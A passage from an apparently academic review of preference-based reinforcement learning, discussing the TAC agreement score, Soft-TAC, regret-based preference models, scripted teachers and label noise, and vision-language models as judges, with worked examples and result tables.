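The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also leave out the work of producing the ranking. Three participants chose correctly every time without TAC.

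The task favoured TAC. Muslimani and colleagues used the true score both to generate the "expert" ranking and to decide which reward function was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse one averaged less than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people tell a working reward from a useless one, but provides little evidence that it helps them choose between two plausible ones.

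In the 2026 study's harder task, participants had to choose eight weights for a reward function in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants saw. All eleven participants got the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also got the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function.

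Agents landed on the pad in 63% of episodes with the TAC group's rewards and in 20% with the control group's. Workload averaged 2.8 out of 7 with TAC and 4.1 without. TAC didn't save much labour, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

The gap in landings is large but rests on very few people. The control group's mean and standard error are both 0.1984, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four participants' rewards never did. Muslimani and colleagues report p = 0.042, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference in workload is still significant on a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.04).

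### Training on the score itself

If a high TAC is desirable, a learning algorithm could try to maximise it directly. Gradient descent can't do this with the original formula, for the same reason that R4 needs soft ranks. Muslimani and colleagues therefore introduced *Soft-TAC*, which replaces the count of concordant and discordant pairs with a smooth curve. For each pair, let y be 1 if the judge prefers A, −1 if the judge prefers B and 0 for a tie. The loss is

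L = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(R(A) − R(B))).

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steep the rise is. As α grows, a concordant pair's contribution to the average approaches 1 and a discordant pair's approaches −1, so the average approaches TAC if there are no ties. A tied pair contributes 0, so Soft-TAC in effect drops it.

With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss for a pair is twice the probability that a Bradley–Terry model with doubled returns gives to the wrong answer. This loss can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as the model gets a pair more badly wrong. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the returns.

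| Return of the preferred trajectory minus the other | Cross-entropy push | Soft-TAC push |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.010 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.420 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

Unlike cross-entropy, Soft-TAC has its largest gradient on pairs with equal predicted returns and almost none on pairs the reward model ranks badly wrong. This helps if the judge made a mistake or responded to something that isn't in the model's input, because no reward function could fit such a pair without fitting others worse. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers has a similar but weaker effect.

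However, training with Soft-TAC can also fail to learn from a correct label. The returns of long trajectories can differ by dozens of points, so an unlucky starting point could leave many pairs with a gradient close to zero. A smaller α would reduce this risk but make the loss a poorer approximation of TAC.

### What the noise theorem guarantees

Muslimani and colleagues proved that wrong labels don't change which reward function minimises the expected Soft-TAC loss, under these conditions:

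- The judge labels each pair wrongly less than half the time. The error rate can vary from pair to pair.
- Some reward function available to the model orders every pair correctly.
- α grows without limit.

In the limit, the loss is 0 for a pair whose order matches its label and 2 for one whose order doesn't. Suppose the judge labels a pair wrongly 30% of the time. A reward function that orders the pair correctly has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and one that orders it incorrectly has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The correct order has the lower expected loss as long as the error rate is below 50%, so a reward function that orders every pair correctly has the lowest total expected loss.

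Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. Training with it would order a single pair correctly given enough labels, but all pairs share the same reward model, and the large updates from wrong labels can distort how the model orders other pairs.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The theorem applies to the average over unlimited data, and the experiments used α = 1. If no available reward function can order every pair correctly, the model has to get some pairs wrong, and errors in the preference data can affect which ones.

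### How Soft-TAC performs

Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy in four domains. They generally report one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

In Lunar Lander, the eight weights were fitted to all 148 preferences ten times with each loss. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad in 70% of episodes, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29 after correction for multiple comparisons). Agents trained on the environment's default reward landed on the pad in 100% of episodes.

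The Soft-TAC experiments on Reacher, a robot-arm task, and Hopper, a hopping task, reused the human ratings from Kharyal and colleagues' study of R4. Each participant's ratings yielded thousands of pairs for training neural networks. In Reacher, Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven participants, with an average return of −23 against −31, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). In Hopper, the average returns were almost equal, at 1,011 and 991 (p = 0.40).

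The clearest gain from Soft-TAC came in Gran Turismo 7. The researchers automatically labelled 1,429 pairs of solo drives, marking the faster lap as preferred, and learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Cross-entropy produced a weight of about 0.5, because a minority of pairs that it couldn't fit influenced the weight as much as all the others combined. Those pairs had largely no effect on Soft-TAC, which usually produced a weight between 7 and 8. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap across 552 cars, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward, and both differences were significant.

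Muslimani and colleagues also learned weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 preferences about driving style. When the experts preferred aggressive driving, Soft-TAC's agents left the track more often than cross-entropy's (7.9 times against 3.9) but did not make significantly more overtaking attempts. When the experts preferred timid driving, Soft-TAC's agents had fewer collisions (1.0 against 2.5) and overtook less, but none of the differences from cross-entropy's agents was significant after correction. Soft-TAC's aggressive and timid agents did differ significantly from each other on every measure.

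### Does a high score predict a good policy?

The Lunar Lander results are a reason not to rely on TAC alone. The default reward always produced successful landings, but its TAC with the expert was only 0.62. The ten cross-entropy rewards had TACs between 0.80 and 0.85, but their average success rate was 50%, with a standard error of 16.7 points. This implies that five of them produced agents that always landed on the pad and five produced agents that never did, even though their TACs differed by at most 0.05. The learned rewards' TACs are also probably inflated, since the models trained on all 148 preferences.

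One possible explanation is that the default reward is easier to learn from. It gives progress towards the pad the same weight as a safe landing, while the learned rewards gave landing between two and 16 times as much weight as progress. TAC measures how well a reward function ranks finished attempts, not how well it guides an agent that is still learning. For a judge who cares only about success, the success-only reward has a perfect TAC of 1, yet it gives an agent that is just starting to learn almost nothing to learn from.

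In the Gran Turismo lap-time experiment, the cross-entropy rewards had a TAC of 0.965 and the Soft-TAC rewards 0.97, but their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds. In the timid-driving experiment, the Soft-TAC rewards had negative TACs, mostly −0.27, but still produced more timid driving than the default reward. The researchers had prevented the weights from going below zero, so the model couldn't penalise overtaking, which probably explains the poor agreement. They also selected the most timid versions of each agent for the final test, which may have made up for some of the reward's faults.

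In the broadest comparison, Kharyal and colleagues used trajectories from training to calculate the TAC between each method's learned reward and the true reward on three of their simulated movement tasks. The table lists those scores alongside the agents' average final returns.

| Method | Walker, walking: TAC | Return | Cheetah, running: TAC | Return | Humanoid, standing: TAC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
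| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |

Kendall's tau can also measure how well TAC predicts the returns. On the walking task, the two orderings are identical, so tau is 1. On the humanoid task, tau is 0.6, and the only disagreements are between methods that all failed. On the cheetah task, tau is −0.2. RbRL ranks last by both TAC and return, but the order of the other four methods is reversed. Among those four, R4 has the highest return but a much lower TAC than the other three.

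With five methods per task, these figures are only suggestive. The scores may also depend on which trajectories were compared. If Kharyal and colleagues scored each method on trajectories from its own agent's training, a method whose agent soon performed well would have had mostly good trajectories to compare, and these are harder to order than a mix of good and bad ones. R4's success on the cheetah task could then partly explain its lower score there.

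A good policy also does not prove that the reward agreed with the judge, as T-REX's result on Q*bert showed. In offline learning, many algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the data, so if the data come from a competent agent, these algorithms can produce a good policy under almost any reward. Choi and colleagues collected new data for their tests of LiRE to avoid this problem.

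## What are people judging when they prefer one behaviour to another?

Learning a reward from a person's choices requires an assumption about how the person made them. The usual assumption is that people compare *partial returns*. A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it, regardless of where the clip started or what could follow. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring one clip to another then depends only on the difference between their partial returns.

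This assumption fails badly when reward is sparse. Suppose the agent in the corridor has the key and stands in cell 4. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, ending in cell 6, and in another it takes two steps away, ending in cell 2. Neither clip reaches the goal, so both partial returns are 0 under the success-only reward. The model therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although almost everyone would presumably choose the first.

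In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) see signs of this in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, where the learned rewards were positive for behaviour that usually came before high reward. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that the judges were considering what was likely to happen after each clip.

Ranking clips by partial return can also put them in the wrong order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened yet.

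### The regret model

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return from state s. If nothing is left to chance, a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ has

regret = V\*(s₀) − [r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V\*(sₙ)].

The term in brackets is the best total still achievable after behaving as the clip shows. Regret is 0 if the clip contains no mistakes and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is a logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

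Discounting reduces later rewards as usual and multiplies V\*(sₙ) by γⁿ. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent in cell 4 with the key is three steps from the goal, so V\* = 0.9² = 0.81, assuming enough time remains. The clip that ends in cell 6 has a regret of 0.81 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. The clip that ends in cell 2, five steps from the goal, has a regret of 0.81 − 0.81 × 0.656 = 0.28. The regret model therefore favours the first clip, although neither contains any reward.

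With no discounting (γ = 1), V\* is 1 wherever the agent still has time to succeed, so moving away from the goal adds no regret until time runs short. In a task that rewards only success, regret therefore reflects progress only if the judge also cares about speed or the deadline is close.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula above would count bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore use the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the clip's steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Buying a lottery ticket at poor odds and winning has a high partial return, but its regret is still positive.

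### What each kind of answer reveals

Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based preferences determine the optimal policies, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of some fixed length:

1. Clips with no mistakes have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so the mistake-free clips come first in the judge's ranking.
2. A reward function that reproduces the judge's preferences must put the same clips first.
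3. Those clips contain every optimal action in every state, and no others.
4. The learned reward and the judge's own reward therefore have the same optimal policies.

The proof works whether the judge answers perfectly or makes random errors. Preferences based on partial return have no such guarantee, even in deterministic environments. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −2, or in two steps with equal rewards. The two-step route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −0.5, but worse if each has a reward of −1.5. A judge who compares single steps by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, because −0.5 and −1.5 are both greater than −2.

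Comparisons of equally long clips also can't reveal a constant added to every reward. If the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Random errors in people's choices don't help identify the constant. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for segments relied on comparing them with an empty segment, and such a comparison would reveal the constant.

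### Testing the models on people

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for getting a van to its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and usually −1 or −2 for each move. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

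The cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

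The regret model also learned better rewards when data were scarce, producing near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model with training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random behaviour. However, the test used a single small game with only six reward weights to learn.

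What people judge also depends on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the preferences that number predicts. Teaching people to calculate one of the two had the same effect in the game they trained on. In a new game, training in partial return still changed people's answers but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the partial return model fitted the answers of people trained in partial return.

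Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect compared with asking which path people preferred. Each group had only nine people. For a sparse-reward task, asking about immediate outcomes would probably be a mistake, because it discourages people from using what they know about progress.

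### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most learning systems still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such a system learns if people actually judge by regret. The answer involves the *optimal advantage function*,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The optimal advantage, A\*, is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so both preference models compare sums over steps. The algorithm fits a function whose sums reproduce the judge's answers. If those answers reflect regret, the function approximates A\*, even though the programmer calls it a reward.

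The table shows the two functions for some steps in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and enough time left to succeed.

| Step | Success-only reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 to cell 2, without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4, without the key | 0 | −0.091 |
| Pushing against the locked door | 0 | −0.039 |
| Cell 6 back to cell 5, with the key | 0 | −0.190 |
| Cell 6 to cell 7, with the key | 1 | 0 |

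For example, the agent in cell 3 without the key is eight steps from the goal, so V\* = 0.9⁷ = 0.478. If it steps to cell 4, its best return is 0.9⁹ = 0.387, so the advantage is −0.091.

An agent that trains on the second column learns from its first wrong step, without needing a success first. Entering the goal now earns nothing, but the optimal policies are unchanged. No step has a positive reward, so the highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets by taking only optimal actions.

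This is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, which a judge who recognises mistakes supplies through comparisons.

In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues fitted a function to 100,000 simulated regret-based preferences, then used it as the reward for Q-learning. The agent learned faster than it did with the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantage function. This may help explain why methods that assume partial return work so well even though that assumption describes people poorly.

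But if a programmer knows that the learned function is an advantage function, reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues prefer this approach because it needs no further trial and error.

They also apply the idea to language models. Developers often train these models as if a conversation ended after each response, which is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, later turns don't affect which response is best, because the best available advantage at every later turn is 0.

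### When the mistake does harm

Using the learned function as a reward is harmless if its highest value in every state is exactly 0. In practice, however, the learned function has errors, which can include a constant added to every value.

Suppose the constant is 0.2 and the corridor has no time limit. An agent in cell 1 with the key can walk to the goal in six steps, each worth 0.2, for a discounted return of 0.94. It can also push against the end wall forever. Each push has an advantage of −0.059, so it earns 0.141 once the constant is added, and the discounted return is 1.41. Pushing has the higher return, so the agent will never finish. A constant of −0.2 would do no harm here, because it penalises each extra step, but it could ruin a task in which the agent should keep going.

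More generally, Knox and colleagues looked at *loops*, sequences of steps that return to the same state. Without discounting, if any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode when it can. They compared training on the learned function with taking its highest-valued action, in 1,080 runs across 90 grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which approach did better.

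Extending clips that reach the end of an episode with extra steps that have a reward of 0 partly fixes this. Suppose one three-step clip enters the goal and then waits for two steps, while another shows three pushes against the wall. With the constant of 0.2, the first totals 0.2 and the second 0.42, so a judge who prefers the first clip shows that these totals are wrong. In the experiments, the extra steps brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing often remained.

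An advantage function depends on the environment as well as the goal. In the corridor, it would still penalise walking right without the key after an engineer had opened the door. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an example in which an agent that confuses means with ends even slightly performs very badly by the true reward.

### What the judge has to know

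The regret model assumes that the judge can recognise optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often have false beliefs about the environment. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot that exits on the left re-enters on the right. They may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that uses the regret model and the grid's true dynamics will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

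One proposal is that people judge the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of what will follow the clip. The learning algorithm fits the reward and this estimate as separate functions, so the estimate can be wrong without distorting the reward. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, one judge believed the edges wrapped around and another did not. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for a reasonably accurate fit.

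This separation has a drawback when reward is sparse. The simulated judges' true reward was 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, so recovering it accurately gives the agent a sparse reward again. The other function contains what the judges knew about progress. An engineer could use that function as a potential for reward shaping, which would leave the optimal policies unchanged even if the judges' beliefs were wrong.

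A judge who understands the environment perfectly can still mislead an agent that never learns to act optimally. A mountain path may be the best route for an expert but a terrible one for a robot that will fall off it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that, for this reason, regret-based preferences can lead to catastrophically bad policies. It proposes a model in which people's preferences depend on how capable they expect the agent to be after training.

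*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism of algorithms that treat every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it. When outcomes depend partly on chance, such an algorithm can attribute the effects of poor behaviour to bad luck. The paper proposes accounting for which policy produced each clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this approach to language models and argues that regret is useful even when outcomes involve no chance.

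### The cost of fitting regret

Partial return is easy to compute because it only requires adding up the reward model's outputs. Regret also requires V\*, which changes whenever the algorithm adjusts the reward. Computing V\* exactly would mean solving a new reinforcement-learning problem at every update.

In their 2022 experiments, Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a collection of policies in advance and estimating V\* from those that did best under the current reward. The method was still slower than fitting partial return, its loss was unstable, and a suitable collection of policies may be hard to find in complex environments.

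*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) removes the need for V\* by learning a policy directly. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the agent's choices. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it, so the algorithm can replace the advantages in the preference model with the log-probabilities of the policy it is learning.

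For example, suppose the current policy gives probability 0.8 to each step of the clip that approaches the goal and 0.2 to each step of the clip that moves away. If the constant is 1, the sums are 2 ln 0.8 = −0.45 and 2 ln 0.2 = −3.22, so the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 94%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match people's answers, without a reward model or any further reinforcement learning.

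### SP3O's middle position

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also do without a reward model, but assume less knowledge on the judge's part. In their model, the judge adds the rewards in a segment to an estimate of how well the *current* policy will do afterwards. The judge doesn't need to know what optimal behaviour looks like, only how the agent tends to behave. The algorithm repeats three steps:

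1. The agent produces trajectories, and the program cuts them into segments of equal length.
2. Judges compare pairs of segments, with many answers per pair. The program converts the share of votes into a difference in return by reversing the logistic function. If 40 out of 50 answers favour a segment, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
3. The program makes the actions in preferred segments more likely and those in the other segments less likely, in proportion to these differences. As in PPO, it limits how much each update can change the policy.

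Assmus and colleagues proved that, if the judges' estimates are accurate, this moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as training on the true reward. They also analysed which segment length works best. Short segments rely heavily on the judge's guess about the future, while long ones give fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, so the updates are noisier.

SP3O was tested on three simulated robots against three other methods without a reward model, which compare whole trajectories. In the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of the segment lengths tried. But a program rather than people gave the answers, using the true reward. It estimated the future from what actually happened later in the same trajectory, which a human judge wouldn't know.

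The program also gave 50 answers for every pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, this comes to about 112,500 answers per policy update, and training took 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

The robots received informative rewards throughout each episode, so the experiments don't show how well SP3O works with sparse reward. Sparse reward could be a problem for its preference model early in training. If the current policy never reaches the goal, its expected future return is 0 everywhere, so a judge who follows the model exactly is indifferent between all failures, as under partial return. A judge who imagines a more capable agent can still prefer the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal.

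## Can a program or an AI model stand in for a human judge?

SP3O needs far more labels than any group of volunteers would give, but even modest experiments take a lot of human judges' time. The judges in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study gave roughly 1,000 labels an hour. At that rate, supplying 20,000 labels to each of ten training runs would take about 200 hours, for one algorithm on one task. Researchers therefore usually replace the person with a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares clips using a reward function hidden from the agent.

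### Six scripted teachers

Early scripted teachers always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. People are less reliable, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added five imperfect teachers to this perfect one.

Two short clips of a robot learning to walk, each three steps long, can show how the teachers differ. In clip A the robot starts fast and slows down, with rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. In clip B it speeds up, with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1.0. The totals are 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B. Two of the teachers use a threshold equal to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward for a clip of the same length. If that average is 1.5, the threshold is 0.15.

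| Teacher | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | Prefer the higher total | A |
| Random choice | Prefer each clip with its Bradley–Terry probability | A 52.5% of the time, B 47.5% |
| Short-sighted | Multiply each reward by 0.9 for every later step in the clip, then prefer the higher total | B, by 1.36 to 1.26 |
| Skipping | Discard the pair if both totals are below the threshold | A, because the totals are above 0.15 |
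| Ties | Declare a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold | Tie |
| Mistakes | Follow the oracle, but reverse 10% of the answers | A 90% of the time, B 10% |

B-Pref uses longer clips, of 25 or 50 steps. In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps about 65% of the weight.

The random teacher errs mostly on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher errs equally often on all pairs. The random teacher's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, this teacher would choose A 73% of the time. The same setting can therefore produce a teacher that errs often on one task and rarely on another.

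### What wrong answers cost

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with PPO as its learning algorithm. PEBBLE, published in 2021, has the agent explore without a reward before the first question and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Both learned fairly well from correct labels, including when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. Softening the labels, a version of Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, barely helped.

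On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties produced better results than the perfect oracle, probably because the oracle labels a pair with the same certainty whether the two totals differ by 10 points or by 0.01.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) measure the damage in *Residual Reward Models*. Their method starts with a reward available in advance, such as one based on the distance from the gripper to a button, and learns a correction to it from preferences. The table shows success rates on a simulated button-pressing task.

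| Training signal | Random choice | 10% mistakes | 15% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Preferences and a hand-written reward | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Preferences and a reward written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Preferences and a reward learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| True reward, no preferences | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

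The results in the random-choice column come from a different base algorithm and shorter training, so only the two columns with mistakes can be compared directly with each other. Human judges in the 2018 Atari experiments made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs, so error rates like these are realistic.

Some methods are much less sensitive to wrong labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduces FB-PbRL, which learns a general representation of the environment before it uses any preferences. On four tasks with the four-legged robot, FB-PbRL's performance declined only gradually as the researchers reversed more of the labels, up to 20%.

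### Scripted teachers usually rank by a dense reward

Lee and colleagues used only dense rewards and left sparse ones to future work because they add the problem of exploration. Cao and colleagues list a true reward for the button-pressing task that gives up to 2 points a step for bringing the gripper near the button, and up to 8 more for pressing it. A scripted teacher therefore picks the clip in which the gripper gets closer, even if neither clip shows a press. The agent never receives this dense reward, but it gets much of the same information from the labels.

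With a success-only reward, the same oracle cannot choose between two failures, because both total 0. A random agent in the corridor succeeds in about 12% of attempts, so 77% of random pairs of attempts would be two failures. If the agent succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, 99.8% of pairs would be. Short clips make ties even more common, because a successful attempt earns its reward in only one step, and any clip without that step also totals 0.

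A sensible teacher would skip these pairs of failures or call them ties, but B-Pref's rules do so only once the agent has started to succeed. Until then, the agent's average return is zero, so the threshold is also zero, and a total of 0 is not below it. The program therefore picks one of the two failures arbitrarily, and the reward model trains on a meaningless label.

Experiments with dense-reward teachers therefore do not show that an agent can learn from feedback about success alone. The same is true of the simulated results for SeqRank, LiRE and R4, whose judges were programs with access to the benchmark's own reward. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments come closer to testing this, because their program judged clips by the games' sparse scores. In the two sparsest games, those labels were not enough without demonstrations.

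### How people's answers differ from a program's

Human preference labels can contradict a benchmark's reward more often than they agree with it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compares the two on two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, from the Adroit set of tasks. In one dataset, 60% of the human labels contradict the reward, and in the other, 55% do. The paper treats these labels as noise and concludes that their quality limits how well its method can perform.

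Carelessness cannot easily explain why judges would contradict the reward more than 50% of the time. A judge who flipped a coin for every pair would contradict it about half the time, and one who sometimes paid attention would do so less often. Unless the datasets are very small or someone reversed the labels, the judges were probably applying a standard of their own.

Agents trained on these labels still did well by the benchmark's measure. FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, and an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14, which the paper attributes to LiRE having to compare the same clip several times. By contrast, when the researchers reversed labels at random on the four-legged robot, every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the share of reversed labels approached 50%.

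One possible explanation is that people recognised good behaviour that a short clip's total reward ranks wrongly. Another is that the labels mattered little, because FB-PbRL's training on the pen tasks also included a term for imitating the recorded actions, which might have produced a reasonable score by itself.

Cao and colleagues observed similar disagreement when five volunteers judged clips of a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide for close cases. Even so, in comparisons like the one they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They do not report how often this happened. Showing the totals probably made the volunteers' answers more like a program's, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that displaying partial returns has this effect.

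The volunteers answered 400 questions per training run, while a scripted teacher answered 5,000 or more on most of the study's other robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE struggled with so few answers. The robot learned faster when the researchers added a reward based on the distance between its gripper and the window, so the volunteers' answers were useful but not sufficient.

Human labels can also be better than scripted ones by the benchmark's own measure. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used scripted labels for most of its simulated tasks. On one dataset of a hopping robot, however, even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective for all the methods compared, so the paper used human labels instead. With these, its own method scored 91, about the same as the 88 achieved with the true reward.

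### Error or information?

If a label contradicts the benchmark reward, the person may have made a mistake or may want something the reward leaves out. Showing them the same pair again would help to tell which, because people rarely make the same slip twice but usually repeat an answer that reflects a different standard. Researchers can also fit a reward model to some of the person's labels and test it on the rest. If it predicts the held-out labels well, the labels follow a pattern, even if they often contradict the benchmark.

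Random mistakes in the labels average out with enough data, so it makes sense for an algorithm to give suspicious labels less weight. But if the person consistently dislikes clumsy movements, an algorithm that filters out the labels reflecting that dislike discards part of what the person was trying to teach. The benchmark score might even improve, because it measures agreement with the hidden reward instead of with the person.

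B-Pref's teachers cannot reproduce this kind of disagreement. Each one calculates its answer from the rewards inside the clip, so none imitates a judge who considers what could happen after the clip ends, as people do if they judge by regret. An algorithm that learns well from all six teachers may therefore still fail with a person.

### Spreading a few human answers

A program can also extend a person's answers without replacing the person. Luu and colleagues start with as few as five or ten labelled pairs and use them to label thousands more:

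1. A pretrained video model converts every clip into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers.
2. The program matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones. It uses *optimal transport*, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance while giving every clip an equal share.
3. If one clip in an unlabelled pair matches mainly preferred clips, and the other matches the clips that lost to them, the program labels the first as better.
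4. The program discards labels with weak scores, and the reward model trains on the rest.

On four offline datasets of walking and hopping robots, training on only ten labelled pairs gave an average score of 65. Adding the generated labels raised the score to 93, compared with 94 for training on the true reward. On four robot-arm tasks, the generated labels raised the success rate from 31% to 68%, compared with 71% for the true reward. Most of the original labels came from a scripted teacher, so these results mainly show that the method can generate useful labels from a few existing ones.

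Luu and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm with a human judge. With five human labels plus the generated ones, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten without the generated labels. With ten human labels, it opened a drawer seven times instead of five. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Vision-language models as judges

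A vision-language model can compare attempts without a person or a hidden reward function. Given an instruction such as "open the drawer" and images from two attempts, it can often identify which came closer to success, even if both failed. This makes it better suited to sparse-reward tasks than a scripted teacher that has only a success test, which can't rank two failed attempts. A language model can make the same kind of comparison from text descriptions in a game such as NetHack.

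RL-VLM-F applied this idea to robot control in 2024. It is the method with two-step questions about pairs of images that Katkuri and colleagues used for comparison. Its main drawback is how long its queries take. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues reproduced its setup with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20,000 preferences per task in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026). Each query takes about five seconds, so even one query per preference would take about 28 hours per task if the queries ran one after another.

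### ROVED: asking only about uncertain pairs

Ghosh and colleagues reduce the number of queries with a method called ROVED. A small *embedding model*, which measures how well an image matches a text, scores each image in a clip against the task description. ROVED provisionally labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the labels are unreliable, and agents trained on such scores alone rarely succeeded.

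ROVED therefore compares each provisional label with the reward model's prediction:

- If the two are reasonably consistent, the label stays.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below 1 in 1,000, ROVED reverses it.
- For pairs in between, ROVED asks a more reliable judge, such as a person or a large vision-language model, until a fixed budget runs out.

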